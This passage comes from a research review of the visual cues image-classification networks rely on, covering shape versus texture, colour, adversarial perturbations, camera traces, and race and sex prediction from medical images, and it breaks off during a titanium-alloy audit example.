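The ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-trained CNNs depend mainly on local shape. Their explanation for the earlier results is that the "texture" in a cue-conflict picture often includes small contours and pieces of silhouette, so a network that follows local shape would appear to follow texture.

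Three networks in the table have almost the same original accuracy, about 93%, yet without local shape they retain 42%, 62% and 73% of it. A general ability to cope with damaged images can't fully explain such differences, because the order of the networks sometimes reverses from one cue to another. The clearest case is a pair of CNNs outside the table, EfficientNet and ConvMixer, which scored 86% and 87% on the original photographs. Without local shape, EfficientNet retained 24% of its accuracy and ConvMixer 44%, but without colour, EfficientNet retained 99% and ConvMixer 89%.

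The 28% figure depends partly on the scoring rule, since a network got no credit if it still ranked the right category first but with less than half the probability. When the researchers gave credit whenever the right category ranked first, the basic ResNet-50 retained 36% without local shape and 84% without texture, and the ranking of the cues stayed the same.

The edges that shuffling adds are a bigger problem. As a control, Burgert's team laid the grid lines from a shuffled image over the original, leaving every square in place. With an 8-by-8 grid, the lines alone cut the basic ResNet-50's retained accuracy to 54%, and full shuffling cut it to 7%. For the ResNet-50 with modern training, the figures were 55% and 34%. The lines account for about half of the loss in the first network and two-thirds in the second, although they also interrupt some real contours. ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN, retained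 91% with the lines and 35% with shuffling. The lines don't explain everything, as the researchers correctly say, but two networks can get different scores for "local shape" partly because the lines reduce one network's accuracy more than the other's.

The same doubt applies to the modern training recipe. It raised ResNet-50's retained accuracy from 28% to 62% when local shape was removed, so the architecture alone doesn't determine the result. But the recipe includes images with rectangles erased or replaced by pieces of other photographs, so the network has already seen many artificial straight edges. It may have learned to use a wider range of cues or to ignore the cuts. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that similarities between training alterations and test operations could affect their results.

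### Everyday photographs, medical images and satellite images

Burgert's team also trained ResNet-50 on five collections each of everyday photographs, medical images, and aerial or satellite images, then removed cues to increasing degrees. On everyday photographs, removing local shape reduced accuracy by far the most. In ImageNet, 88% of the 1,000 classes lost more accuracy from shuffling than from the bilateral filter. Corn, zebra, spider's web and stone wall, which all have distinctive surface patterns, were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape.

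On the medical collections, shape mattered less and colour mattered more. Converting images to greyscale substantially reduced accuracy on most of them, but not on chest X-rays, which are already grey. Smoothing out texture reduced accuracy moderately on microscope images of tissue and blood cells, but had little effect on photographs of retinas and skin lesions.

The networks trained on satellite and aerial images relied most on texture. Smoothing the images lowered accuracy on all five collections, as one might expect when the classes include fields and residential areas, which have a typical pattern but no typical outline. Converting the images to greyscale also lowered accuracy noticeably.

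These comparisons use the same architecture but different training. The main results for everyday photographs come from networks pretrained on ImageNet, while the medical and satellite networks started from random weights. Pretraining the satellite networks on ImageNet reduced their losses from removing texture or colour by up to 20% and increased their losses from removing shape by up to 7%. Networks trained on everyday photographs from random weights were more sensitive to texture and colour than the pretrained ones. Some of the gap between everyday and satellite images therefore comes from ImageNet pretraining rather than from the images.

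### Matching the damage

Jiang and colleagues argue that blur and distortion can destroy different amounts of information about the categories, so one should know these amounts before comparing the losses the two operations cause. Their Semantic Degradation Index estimates the amounts without using the networks under test.

The method uses a fixed procedure to turn each image into a list of numbers. It shrinks the image to 128 by 128 pixels and divides it into 21 overlapping regions: the whole image, its quarters and its sixteenths. It records the strength of patterns of different sizes and directions in each region, separately for red, green and blue. Standard statistical methods then compress these numbers and find up to 15 combinations that best separate the 16 categories in the clean photographs.

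In this space, each image *i* is a point *z*<sub>*i*</sub>. Category *k* has *n*<sub>*k*</sub> images with their centre at *μ*<sub>*k*</sub>, and the centre of all the images is *μ*. The spread between categories and the spread within them are

*S*<sub>B</sub> = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *n*<sub>*k*</sub> ‖*μ*<sub>*k*</sub> − *μ*‖²

*S*<sub>W</sub> = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> Σ<sub>*i* in *k*</sub> ‖*z*<sub>*i*</sub> − *μ*<sub>*k*</sub>‖²

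Their ratio, *J* = *S*<sub>B</sub>/*S*<sub>W</sub>, is large when each category forms a tight cluster far from the others. The index is the share of this separation that an operation destroys:

SDI = 1 − *J*<sub>altered</sub> / *J*<sub>clean</sub>

If *J* is 4 for the clean photographs and 1 after blurring, for example, the index is 0.75. The researchers calculated the index at different strengths of Gaussian blur and grid distortion, then compared the networks' retained accuracy where the two operations had similar index values. In these comparisons, all five CNNs retained less accuracy under blur. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these CNNs rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of Burgert's result.

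It's hard to tell how much of this reversal comes from the matching, because the operations changed as well. Burgert's human comparison used patch shuffling and a bilateral filter, while Jiang and colleagues used grid distortion and Gaussian blur. They also report retained accuracy at one strength of each operation, chosen without matching:

| Network | Gaussian blur | Grid distortion | Greyscale |
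|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64% | 72% | 88% |
| ConvNeXt | 64% | 75% | 90% |
| EfficientNet | 75% | 73% | 94% |
| InceptionV3 | 67% | 70% | 90% |
| MobileNetV4 | 71% | 72% | 95% |
| Average of five vision transformers | 84% | 84% | 96% |

Four of the five CNNs lost more to blur than to distortion in this unmatched comparison. So the choice of operations and strengths was enough to reverse the ranking for most of them, even without the index. Applying the index to the shuffled and filtered images that produced Burgert's result would test it better.

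Jiang and colleagues had good reasons to avoid shuffling, which creates false edges and mixes up backgrounds. But distortion removes different information. It bends a dog's ear but leaves it connected, whereas a 6-by-6 shuffle may cut the ear in two and move the halves apart. A network that depends on local shape could therefore do quite well on distorted images. Gaussian blur reduces the match between outlines by about a third, so some of the loss that Jiang's team attributes to texture may come from shape.

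The index also depends on its handcrafted measurements, and two operations that damage these equally may do unequal damage to the information a trained network uses. The measurements record pattern strength position by position, so a contour that has moved may count as damage even when it is easy to recognise. If so, the index would overstate the harm from distortion and match a mild distortion with a severe blur, which would make CNNs look more reliant on texture than they are. The method also fits up to 512 combinations of measurements to only 800 photographs and calculates the clean separation on those same photographs. Some of that separation may be specific to those images and disappear under almost any change.

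Three other ways of measuring separation gave broadly similar trends, but this doesn't address the choice of measurements. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the operations, models, images and measurements they used. Their objection to unmatched comparisons is convincing, but neither study shows whether CNNs in general rely more on shape or texture.

Comparisons between networks under a single operation are safer, because every network receives the same damaged images. Under Gaussian blur, retained accuracy ranged from 64% for ResNet-50 to 93% for DeiT3, a vision transformer. Researchers also used each network's activity to predict brain scans of eight people, and altering the images made the predictions worse, but less so for transformers. The networks differ in training as well as architecture, so the transformers' advantage may not come from their design.

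### Recognising the whole object

When photographs were cut into nine large squares, people lost under 4% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 17%. Both can usually recognise an object from one part, such as a head or a wheel, without the overall arrangement of its parts. People can use that arrangement when they have to, but a removal test can't show whether a network can too.

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested this with pictures made of 16 square pieces that form, for instance, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. They made the pictures with a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. At each step, the model computed one set of changes to make the picture more like a wolf and another to make the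 rearranged picture more like an elephant. It then put the second set back into the original order and combined it with the first.

The test has 72 pairs of pictures showing nine kinds of animal. A network gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals:

score = pairs with both pictures right / all pairs

Independent random guesses would score 1/81, or about 1.2%. A network that looked at the pieces and ignored their order would give the same answer to both pictures, so it would score zero. BagNets, the CNNs limited to small patches, scored between 1% and 6%. They could have used the joins between neighbouring pieces, so their low scores suggest that the joins don't reveal the answer.

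Models with similar ImageNet accuracy differed greatly on this test. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained on labelled images, classified 76.4% of ImageNet test images correctly. A SigLIP model of the same size, trained on images with captions, classified 75.0% correctly. On the anagrams, ViT-B/16 scored 23.6% and the SigLIP model scored 77.8%. The scoring enlarges such gaps because a model must classify both pictures in a pair correctly. If success on the two pictures were independent, these scores would correspond to about 49% and 88% of single pictures, which is still a large difference.

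However, the pictures are painted animals on grey backgrounds. SigLIP's training data may have included many more paintings than the other network's, so these pictures may be easier for it for reasons unrelated to arrangement. Doshi and colleagues show more directly that another high-scoring model, DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, depends on comparing distant parts of the picture. They limited which patches could exchange information in one layer at a time. When each patch could use only patches one or two steps away, the anagram score fell sharply, especially in the middle layers. When it could use only patches further away, the score barely changed. The same restriction had less effect on the low-scoring ViT-B/16.

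The anagram score also differs from the cue-conflict shape score, with a correlation of 0.64 across 86 models. Training on stylised images greatly increases the preference for shape but made little or no difference to the anagram score. A network can apparently learn to ignore texture without learning to put the parts of an object together.

Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a larger comparison in *iScience* in September 2026. According to the Swiss newspaper Südostschweiz, in *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they tested people and more than 200 networks on altered versions of 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some were solid black silhouettes, and some showed only a patch of surface, such as fur. Others filled the picture with many small copies of the object, which kept the inner details but destroyed the overall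 outline. No network reproduced people's pattern of results across all conditions, and the networks did worse than people whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone.

That account compares networks with people, so it leaves open whether networks of similar accuracy differed from one another. The result is consistent with the high anagram scores, because an anagram still has eyes, fur and shading, while a silhouette has only an outline and looks unlike most training images. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-like Vision* reached a similar conclusion to the New York study. It tested 50 people and over 1,000 models on objects with broken outlines. People were accurate even when few pieces of the outline remained, and the models benefited much less than people did from having more pieces.

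*CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026) argues that CNNs prefer texture because of their architecture, and that more data or more varied training images will not remove this preference. The anagram results partly support this, since the highest scores all came from transformers and ResNet-50 scored only 17%. But the transformer trained on labelled images scored just 24%, far below transformers trained in other ways. So changing the architecture isn't enough, and the training also matters a great deal.

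### Colour in photographs

Removing colour from everyday photographs usually reduced accuracy less than removing shape or texture. In Burgert and colleagues' test, the 12 networks retained between 86% and 99% of their accuracy in greyscale, and people retained practically all of it. Jiang and colleagues found that greyscale reduced accuracy less than blur or distortion did in all ten of their networks. When Burgert's team removed two cues at once, networks did best with shape alone, worse with texture alone, and lost almost all their accuracy with colour alone.

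This is consistent with the planted-cue experiments, in which networks strongly favoured colour, because colour predicted the label perfectly in those experiments. It seldom does in ordinary photographs, since cars come in every colour and many animals are brown.

Converting images to greyscale removes colour, while swapping their red, green and blue values gives objects the wrong colours. Burgert's team tried both. The results were mostly similar, but the network trained on skin lesions lost more accuracy with wrong colours than with none. A greyscale test alone would have underestimated how much misleading colour could reduce that network's accuracy.

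*Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition* (Ge, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) tested how much a network could learn from each cue alone. The researchers picked three groups of ImageNet classes that seemed to depend mainly on shape, texture or colour. They reduced each object to a depth map of its shape, four grey patches of its surface, or a scrambled image that kept its colours but not its layout. They then trained a separate small CNN on each kind of image and showed the same images to 109 people. The table shows the networks' accuracy, followed by the people's.

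| Classes chosen for | Shape only | Texture only | Colour only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape (12 classes) | 90% / 90% | 84% / 49% | 71% / 17% |
| Texture (14 classes) | 64% / 33% | 81% / 40% | 65% / 11% |
| Colour (17 classes) | 70% / 32% | 73% / 20% | 82% / 47% |

For every group of classes, the networks and the people both did best with the cue the researchers expected. The networks used colour and texture far better than people did, but the networks had trained on hundreds of these altered images per class, while the people had only two ordinary examples of each class. The scrambling also preserves how much coarse and fine detail an image contains, so the "colour only" images include a little information about texture.

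These networks show how much label information each cue carries, not how much an ordinary classifier relies on it. Colour alone was enough for 71% accuracy on the classes chosen for shape, but a network trained on complete photographs of the same classes might hardly use it. Ge and colleagues also trained a network to combine the three kinds of image and estimated how much each contributed to its answers. Colour contributed most for bird photographs, probably because the birds all have similar outlines and feathers. For images of toy vehicles, shape contributed most for boats, and colour for military vehicles, which were always green.

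Mütze, Grabowsky and colleagues (2024), in *On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation*, applied the same idea to labelling every pixel in a scene as road, car, sky and so on. To isolate colour, they trained networks that received only one pixel at a time. Neither shape nor texture was clearly more useful, but shape and colour together worked surprisingly well without texture. The ranking of the cues was almost the same for CNNs and transformers. The networks trained on shape did best on small objects and along object edges.

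## Cues that people cannot see

Researchers can test for colour, texture and outline because they know what to remove or recombine. Unseen cues are harder to test, and the term covers three situations. An imperceptible cue is one that people can't detect even when they know about it, such as a change of two brightness levels spread over a whole photograph. An unnoticed cue is visible, and people could learn to use it if someone pointed it out. An unidentified cue is one that researchers infer only because a model gives right answers that no known cue explains. Scimeca and colleagues, for example, suspected an unidentified cue in their photographs of faces. Such a cue may later turn out to be imperceptible or unnoticed.

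### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a classifier give a wrong answer. To find one, a program keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the pixels instead. It calculates how each pixel affects the score for some wrong label, shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises that score, and repeats. It also keeps the total change within a limit ε:

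√(sum of the squared changes to all pixel values) ≤ ε

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) limited the change to each CIFAR-10 picture to a Euclidean distance of 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. If the change is spread evenly, each number moves by about 0.009, roughly two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. A person sees the same picture as before, but a ResNet-50 that classified 95.3% of the unaltered test pictures correctly got none of the altered ones right.

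Ilyas and colleagues proposed that the perturbations behind these failures alter real cues, which people can't see but which predict the label on new images. A network trained only for accuracy would learn such cues along with visible ones such as ears and tails. Many researchers had previously treated the failures as aberrations, caused by the huge number of possible images or by quirks of a limited training set.

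Their definitions use two classes, with the label *y* equal to +1 or −1. A feature is any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. A feature is useful if, for some ρ above zero,

average of *y* · *f*(*x*) ≥ ρ

It is robustly useful if it still points to the right class after the worst allowed perturbation δ of each image. For some γ above zero,

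average of [ minimum over δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ) ] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature has a positive average on unaltered photographs, but a perturbation can push that average below zero. Suppose a measurement of the fish's stripes averages 0.8 on the museum's photographs and a perturbation can lower this by 0.3. The worst case is 0.5, so the stripes are a robust feature. A measurement of the camera pattern might average 0.9, but a perturbation could lower it by 1.5, to −0.6, so that it indicates the wrong fish. Ordinary training would still favour the camera pattern slightly, because it is more useful on unaltered photographs.

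Whether a feature is robust depends on which perturbations the researcher allows. Human perception isn't part of the definition, but it becomes relevant because the researcher allows only changes too small for people to see.

### Training on robust features

To test whether non-robust features come from the data, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove them from the training pictures. They began with a network that had gone through adversarial training and so resisted perturbations fairly well. For each training picture *x*, a program took another picture at random and adjusted its pixels until the robust network responded to it almost as it did to *x*. In symbols, it looked for a picture *x*<sub>r</sub> that minimises

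‖*g*(*x*<sub>r</sub>) − *g*(*x*)‖

where *g* is the activity in the last layer before the label scores. The new picture received the label of *x*. Since the starting picture had no connection with that label, any feature that the robust network ignored should no longer predict it.

The researchers then trained a new network on the rebuilt pictures in the ordinary way. As a control, they rebuilt the pictures again using an ordinary network's activity. These mostly resembled the random starting pictures, so many of their labels would look wrong to a person. The table shows accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test pictures, without perturbations and with perturbations of two sizes.

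| Training | Unaltered | Perturbed, ε = 0.25 | Perturbed, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, on pictures rebuilt from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on pictures rebuilt from the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The last two networks differ in accuracy by only 2.3 points on unaltered pictures, but with the smaller perturbation, one still classifies almost half the pictures correctly and the other almost none. Both were trained in the ordinary way, so the difference must come mainly from what their training pictures contained.

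The rebuilding is only approximate, because Ilyas and colleagues could not check that every other feature had become useless. The rebuilt pictures might also have passed on peculiarities of the network that produced them, but the researchers got the same results when they trained networks with other architectures on the same pictures.

### Training on labels that look wrong

In their second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether a network can learn to classify from non-robust features alone. They chose a wrong label for each training picture, perturbed the picture until an ordinary network gave that label, and stored it under that label. A picture that still looked exactly like a cat might now have the label "ship". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with the correct labels.

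In one version they picked the wrong labels at random, so the visible object gave almost no information about the label. In the other they gave each class the next label on the list, so all cats, for example, were labelled "deer". They used CIFAR-10 and a set of ImageNet photographs grouped into nine categories.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine categories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
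| Perturbed, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, labels moved by one class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The chance score is harder to state for the ImageNet set because 118 of its 203 original classes are dog breeds.

The version with moved labels works like a planted-cue experiment. During training, the visible object and the perturbation both predict the label, but on the test pictures the two cues conflict. For example, the network was trained on pictures of cats labelled "deer", and on pictures labelled "cat" that contained the non-robust features of cats. An unaltered test picture of a cat has both the visible cat and those features. A network that followed the visible object would get every test picture wrong. This one got 43.7% right, so on those pictures it followed patterns that people don't see.

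Non-robust features could also explain why a perturbation computed for one network often fools another. If both networks learned the same unseen cue, changing that cue would mislead both. Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to perturb the relabelled pictures, then trained five architectures on them. The architectures that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's perturbations. This fits the explanation, but five architectures is a small sample, and a network that resembles ResNet-50 in other ways might score high on both measures.

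### Objections and other explanations

In a 2019 discussion of these results in the online journal *Distill*, Gabriel Goh pointed out that a perturbation towards "cat" might also make a picture very slightly more catlike in its robust features. A network could learn from this leakage when the wrong labels were random. Goh estimated the effect, and according to Ilyas and colleagues, the leakage could account for a small amount of the test accuracy. It is less of a problem when each label is shifted by one class, because the robust features then point strongly to the wrong answer.

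Goh also questioned the definition. A feature that combined a robust property that predicts the label with a fragile one that does not would count as useful and non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows this, but reply that such features could not produce their results, because the perturbations would change only the fragile part, and a network that learned from that part could not classify normal pictures.

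Preetum Nakkiran, another contributor, constructed perturbations that fooled one network but did not transfer to others. A new network trained to predict labels from these perturbations did not learn to classify normal pictures. So a perturbation can exploit a flaw in one network without changing any real cue. Ilyas and colleagues agree that non-robust features need not explain every adversarial example. They also say Nakkiran's result supports their account of transfer, because the perturbations that did not transfer also did not help a new network learn to classify normal pictures.

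*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes perturbations that exploit features of the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. A network's vulnerability to perturbations therefore does not by itself show that it relies on a cue people cannot see. Training a second network on the perturbed images is a better test, because a flaw specific to the first network should not help the second classify normal images.

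A real non-robust feature may still depend on something people can see. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of these features respond to small but highly predictive parts of visible objects, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A perturbation could disturb a network's response to the whiskers without visibly changing them.

How useful non-robust features are also seems to depend on how a network learns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that they transfer poorly to training methods that don't use labels, while natural image features transfer much better. This limits the 2019 claim but doesn't contradict it, because that claim counted a feature as useful if it predicted the label. The finding suggests that the unseen patterns are closer to shortcuts for training with labels than to general properties of cats and ships.

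Other recent work looks for the cause inside the network. Superposition is the storage of more features in a layer than the layer has units. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of ResNet-18, which calculates 1,000 label scores from a layer of 512 numbers. The layer can't give each feature its own independent direction, so the directions overlap. If feature *i* has strength *a*<sub>*i*</sub> and direction **v**<sub>*i*</sub>, the network's reading of feature *j* is

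*a*<sub>*j*</sub> + Σ<sub>*i* ≠ *j*</sub> *a*<sub>*i*</sub> (**v**<sub>*i*</sub> · **v**<sub>*j*</sub>)

The sum is interference from other features. Suppose that 100 features each overlap with "whiskers" by 0.05. If an ordinary image activates five of them at full strength, they add 0.25 to the "whiskers" reading. A perturbation that raises all 100 by 0.2 adds 1.0, as much as if the whiskers were fully present. The perturbation would look like noise, because the 100 features don't need to have anything in common except their overlap with "whiskers".

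*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports three experiments on toy models and ResNet-18, and concludes that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. But interference inside one network doesn't by itself explain how a second network could learn to classify normal pictures from the first one's perturbations. The two networks would also need overlapping features in similar places. Similar training data might produce that similarity, so the accounts based on data and on superposition could both be partly right.

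### Fine detail in images

Some candidate cues lie in the finest detail of an image. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, ranging from broad changes of brightness to stripes that alternate from one pixel to the next. *High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) uses this to split each image in two. A Fourier transform calculates the strength of every wave pattern. The waves below a chosen frequency *r* then form one image, *x*<sub>*l*</sub>, and the rest form another, *x*<sub>*h*</sub>, so that

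*x* = *x*<sub>*l*</sub> + *x*<sub>*h*</sub>

With a suitable *r*, *x*<sub>*l*</sub> looks like a slightly blurred copy of the original, while *x*<sub>*h*</sub> looks almost empty. The paper assumes that people perceive only *x*<sub>*l*</sub>, while a CNN takes in both. People therefore label images based on *x*<sub>*l*</sub>, but if something in *x*<sub>*h*</sub> happens to correlate with those labels, the CNN can use it to reduce its error. The paper shows that the assumption holds for some images and offers this as one explanation among others for why CNNs behave in ways that people find unintuitive.

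High frequencies in an image include visible details, such as sharp edges and fur, as well as patterns too fine for people to notice. How much of the high-frequency content a person can see depends on the cut-off. Tests that blur images to remove texture also remove the patterns people cannot see, and losing them may explain part of the drop in accuracy.

### Traces of cameras and compression

The faint camera pattern in the museum's photographs is an example of a cue that researchers can identify exactly, because image files often record how a camera took a picture and how software processed it. Ramos and colleagues trained classifiers to decode such details from image networks, and got the best results with networks trained to match images with captions. With some of these networks, the classifiers could tell which of six levels of JPEG compression a picture had gone through with over 80%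 accuracy, compared with about 17% for guessing.

Testing for camera details needs more care because people photograph different things with different cameras. A classifier might recognise birds and infer a long lens. The researchers therefore covered 95% of each picture, which was enough to prevent the networks from recognising its content. From the remaining border, a classifier could still identify which of nine manufacturers had made the camera. Its accuracy was above 20% for every caption-trained network and above 30% for a few, compared with 11% by chance.

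To test whether these traces affect the networks' usefulness, Ramos and colleagues took 730 pairs of photographs. Each pair showed the same object or scene from the same angle, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. A network received one photograph and had to find its partner in a collection. The networks did worse when the other photographs in the collection, the distractors, came from the same type of camera as the photograph they received. One network was nearly perfect with distractors from the other type of camera but fell below 85% with distractors from the same type. The similarity that the networks computed between two photographs therefore depended partly on the camera.

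Networks trained without labels or captions were generally less sensitive to compression and other processing, probably because their training heavily alters the colours and sharpness of images. To see whether the sensitivity came from the training data, Stojnić and colleagues measured how strongly compression settings were associated with object classes, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association). The association was 0.047 in the usual ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version with about 21,000 classes. Networks trained on the larger version were more sensitive to compression and camera traces, but the two collections also differ in size and classes, so this comparison is only suggestive.

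Their experiments with artificial links between compression and class are more convincing. Stronger links made the compression settings easier to decode and made them interfere more with object recognition. The camera's manufacturer and aperture also became easier to decode, although only the compression had changed, so the networks appear to have learned to respond to a broad range of low-level traces. When the researchers assigned compression settings at random, a classifier could decode them from the network's activity only slightly better than chance, and less well than from a network trained on the original ImageNet. The original ImageNet may therefore link compression to class strongly enough to teach networks the cue. However, random compression also trains a network to ignore compression, which could explain some of the difference.

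Stojnić and colleagues found similar associations in captioned photographs from the web. Photographs of football, for example, tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. They trained networks on three sets of 6.4 million photographs in which camera settings were correlated with the subject to different degrees. The stronger the correlation, the more the camera interfered with object recognition and the worse the networks did on ordinary recognition tests.

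Some of these traces, such as those left by mild compression, are imperceptible. Others are visible but unnoticed, such as the flattened perspective from a long focal length or the blurred background from a wide aperture, though a photographer could spot both. When the researchers randomly changed the colours of training images, blurred them and turned some grey, the networks became much less sensitive to both processing and camera traces. The researchers also added one linear layer to frozen networks and trained it to hide compression settings, which reduced sensitivity to other traces as well. But the traces can be useful, and they partly explain why certain networks are good at telling generated images from real photographs.

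### Race in medical images

Researchers discovered some unseen cues in medical images because networks could predict patients' self-reported race, a task that radiologists generally consider impossible. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to do this, treating race as a social category rather than a biological one. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random member of a group than to a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The networks reached 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms, including tests on data from other hospitals.

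The researchers then tried to find the cue. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the networks still predicted race well within groups of patients with similar body-mass index. Diagnoses alone gave an AUC of at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build had an AUC of 0.65, far below the networks' results of over 0.95. Removing the brightest pixels, which mostly show bone, made little difference to the networks' performance.

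The signal was also hard to trace to one location or scale. Networks usually predicted almost as well from one-ninth of a chest X-ray as from the whole image. They could use images containing only coarse structure, and they also did well on images containing only fine detail, in which people could no longer make out any anatomy. Even at 4 by 4 pixels, they predicted better than chance. Because prediction still worked after so many different alterations, the cue is unlikely to be a single local mark, and there may well be several cues.

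*Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (Burns, Zaiman and colleagues, 2023) reports one such cue, the mix of greys in an X-ray. The researchers counted how many pixels had each shade of grey in each of 298,827 X-rays and gave models only those counts. The best model distinguished Black patients from all others with an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.99 for networks given the full images. The mix of greys therefore carries part of the information about race, but much remains unexplained. Grey levels also reflect body build and the settings of the machine. When the researchers held both voltage and exposure constant, a network using the counts did worse, while networks using the full images did as well as before.

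Other studies point to how technicians take the images. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite a 2024 study by Lotter that identified recording conditions, such as the direction of the view, as major contributors to race prediction. *RadDiff* (2026) trained a vision transformer to predict race from 15,000 chest X-rays, compared the images that it classified most confidently, and attributed the transformer's success largely to non-biological factors. But Gichoya and colleagues found that networks still predicted race well when all the images came from one hospital or one type of equipment, so differences between sites can't be the whole explanation.

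*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) used generated images to show which visible changes accompany a change in a network's prediction. More conspicuous bones raised the predicted probability that a patient was Black, while larger upper lungs and higher collarbones lowered it. The experts who reviewed the images thought the collarbones' height might reflect the direction of the X-ray beam, but if so, the effect should have been the reverse. The generated images made a previously unidentified cue visible but did not show why it predicts race.

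The cues also vary with the type of scan. *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, a 2025 study of heart MRI, found that networks predicted race very accurately from whole images but less accurately from images cropped tightly around the heart. Covering the heart made little difference. The networks responded most to fat under the skin and to image artefacts. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that predictions of age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart worked at other institutions. Predictions of race were less accurate, didn't transfer well and seemed to depend on other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

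None of this shows that a network trained to diagnose disease relies on race. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Ben Glocker and colleagues, 2023) and a companion study examined this question. According to Sutariya and Petersen's summary, race could be decoded about as well from networks trained on a single disease as from a network trained only on ImageNet photographs. Diagnostic training had therefore added little or no information about race.

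Sutariya and Petersen could predict race from their own diagnostic networks with an AUC of 0.64 on patients from the training hospital's collection and 0.62 on an outside collection. Cropping the X-rays to the lungs lowered the AUC on the outside collection to 0.59, with almost no loss of diagnostic performance, but did not lower it on the training hospital's collection. Gichoya and colleagues reported much higher values, but they trained their networks directly on race. Sutariya and Petersen also used only frontal views and asked the harder question of how much information about race remained in a network trained for diagnosis.

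### Sex in retinal photographs

In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported a network that predicted a person's sex from photographs of the back of the eye with an AUC of 0.97. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, a 2025 study, reports that ophthalmologists do no better than chance at this task. Its own model predicted sex well even for patients with diabetic eye disease.

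Yamashita and colleagues then measured visible properties of the photographs to look for differences that people could use. A letter about that work by Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, noted that nobody had yet replicated the original network's result. A year later, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) came close to replicating it in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* gives the details. The 2021 model, trained on 175,825 photographs, had an AUC of 0.93 and was right 86.5% of the time, falling to 78.6% on photographs from elsewhere. The drop suggests that some of what it had learned was specific to the original collection.

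Measurable colour differences partly explain how networks can predict sex from fundus photographs. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* (2024) describes an index of sex built from such measurements with conventional statistics. Anyone can see the colours, but a small average difference between groups is hard to notice in single photographs. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) still describes the specific features behind the networks' predictions as elusive.

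Different networks may use different cues. For Korot and colleagues' model, the most important region appeared to be the fovea, the small pit responsible for the sharpest vision. For a network by Munk and colleagues, which had an AUC of 0.80 on similar photographs, it appeared to be the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. This is only weak evidence that the networks relied on different cues, because they also differed in accuracy and training data, and maps of important regions can mislead. A person looking at the photographs would have had no reason to expect either region to matter.

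## Audits of medical and scientific image models

In an audit, researchers examine a trained model to find out which cues it uses. They usually have no complete list of the cues in the images, because they did not create the images themselves. They identify likely cues, then either change those cues in the images or test the model on new data where the cues no longer predict the answer. The most direct audit of two models with similar accuracy comes from materials science.

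### Two networks and a titanium alloy

Ti–6Al–4V is a titanium alloy that contains about 6% aluminium and 4% vanadium. Its atoms can form two crystal structures, or phases, called alpha and beta, and the proportions affect the metal's strength. To measure them, researchers send a beam of X-rays through a sample. Layers of atoms a distance *d* apart reflect X-rays of wavelength *λ* strongly only at angles *θ* that satisfy Bragg's law:

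*nλ* = 2*d* sin *θ*

Here *n* is any whole number. The alpha and beta phases have different layer spacings, so they reflect at different angles. On a flat detector, the reflections from many small crystals form rings of spots, and the relative brightness of the two phases' rings indicates how much of each phase the metal contains.

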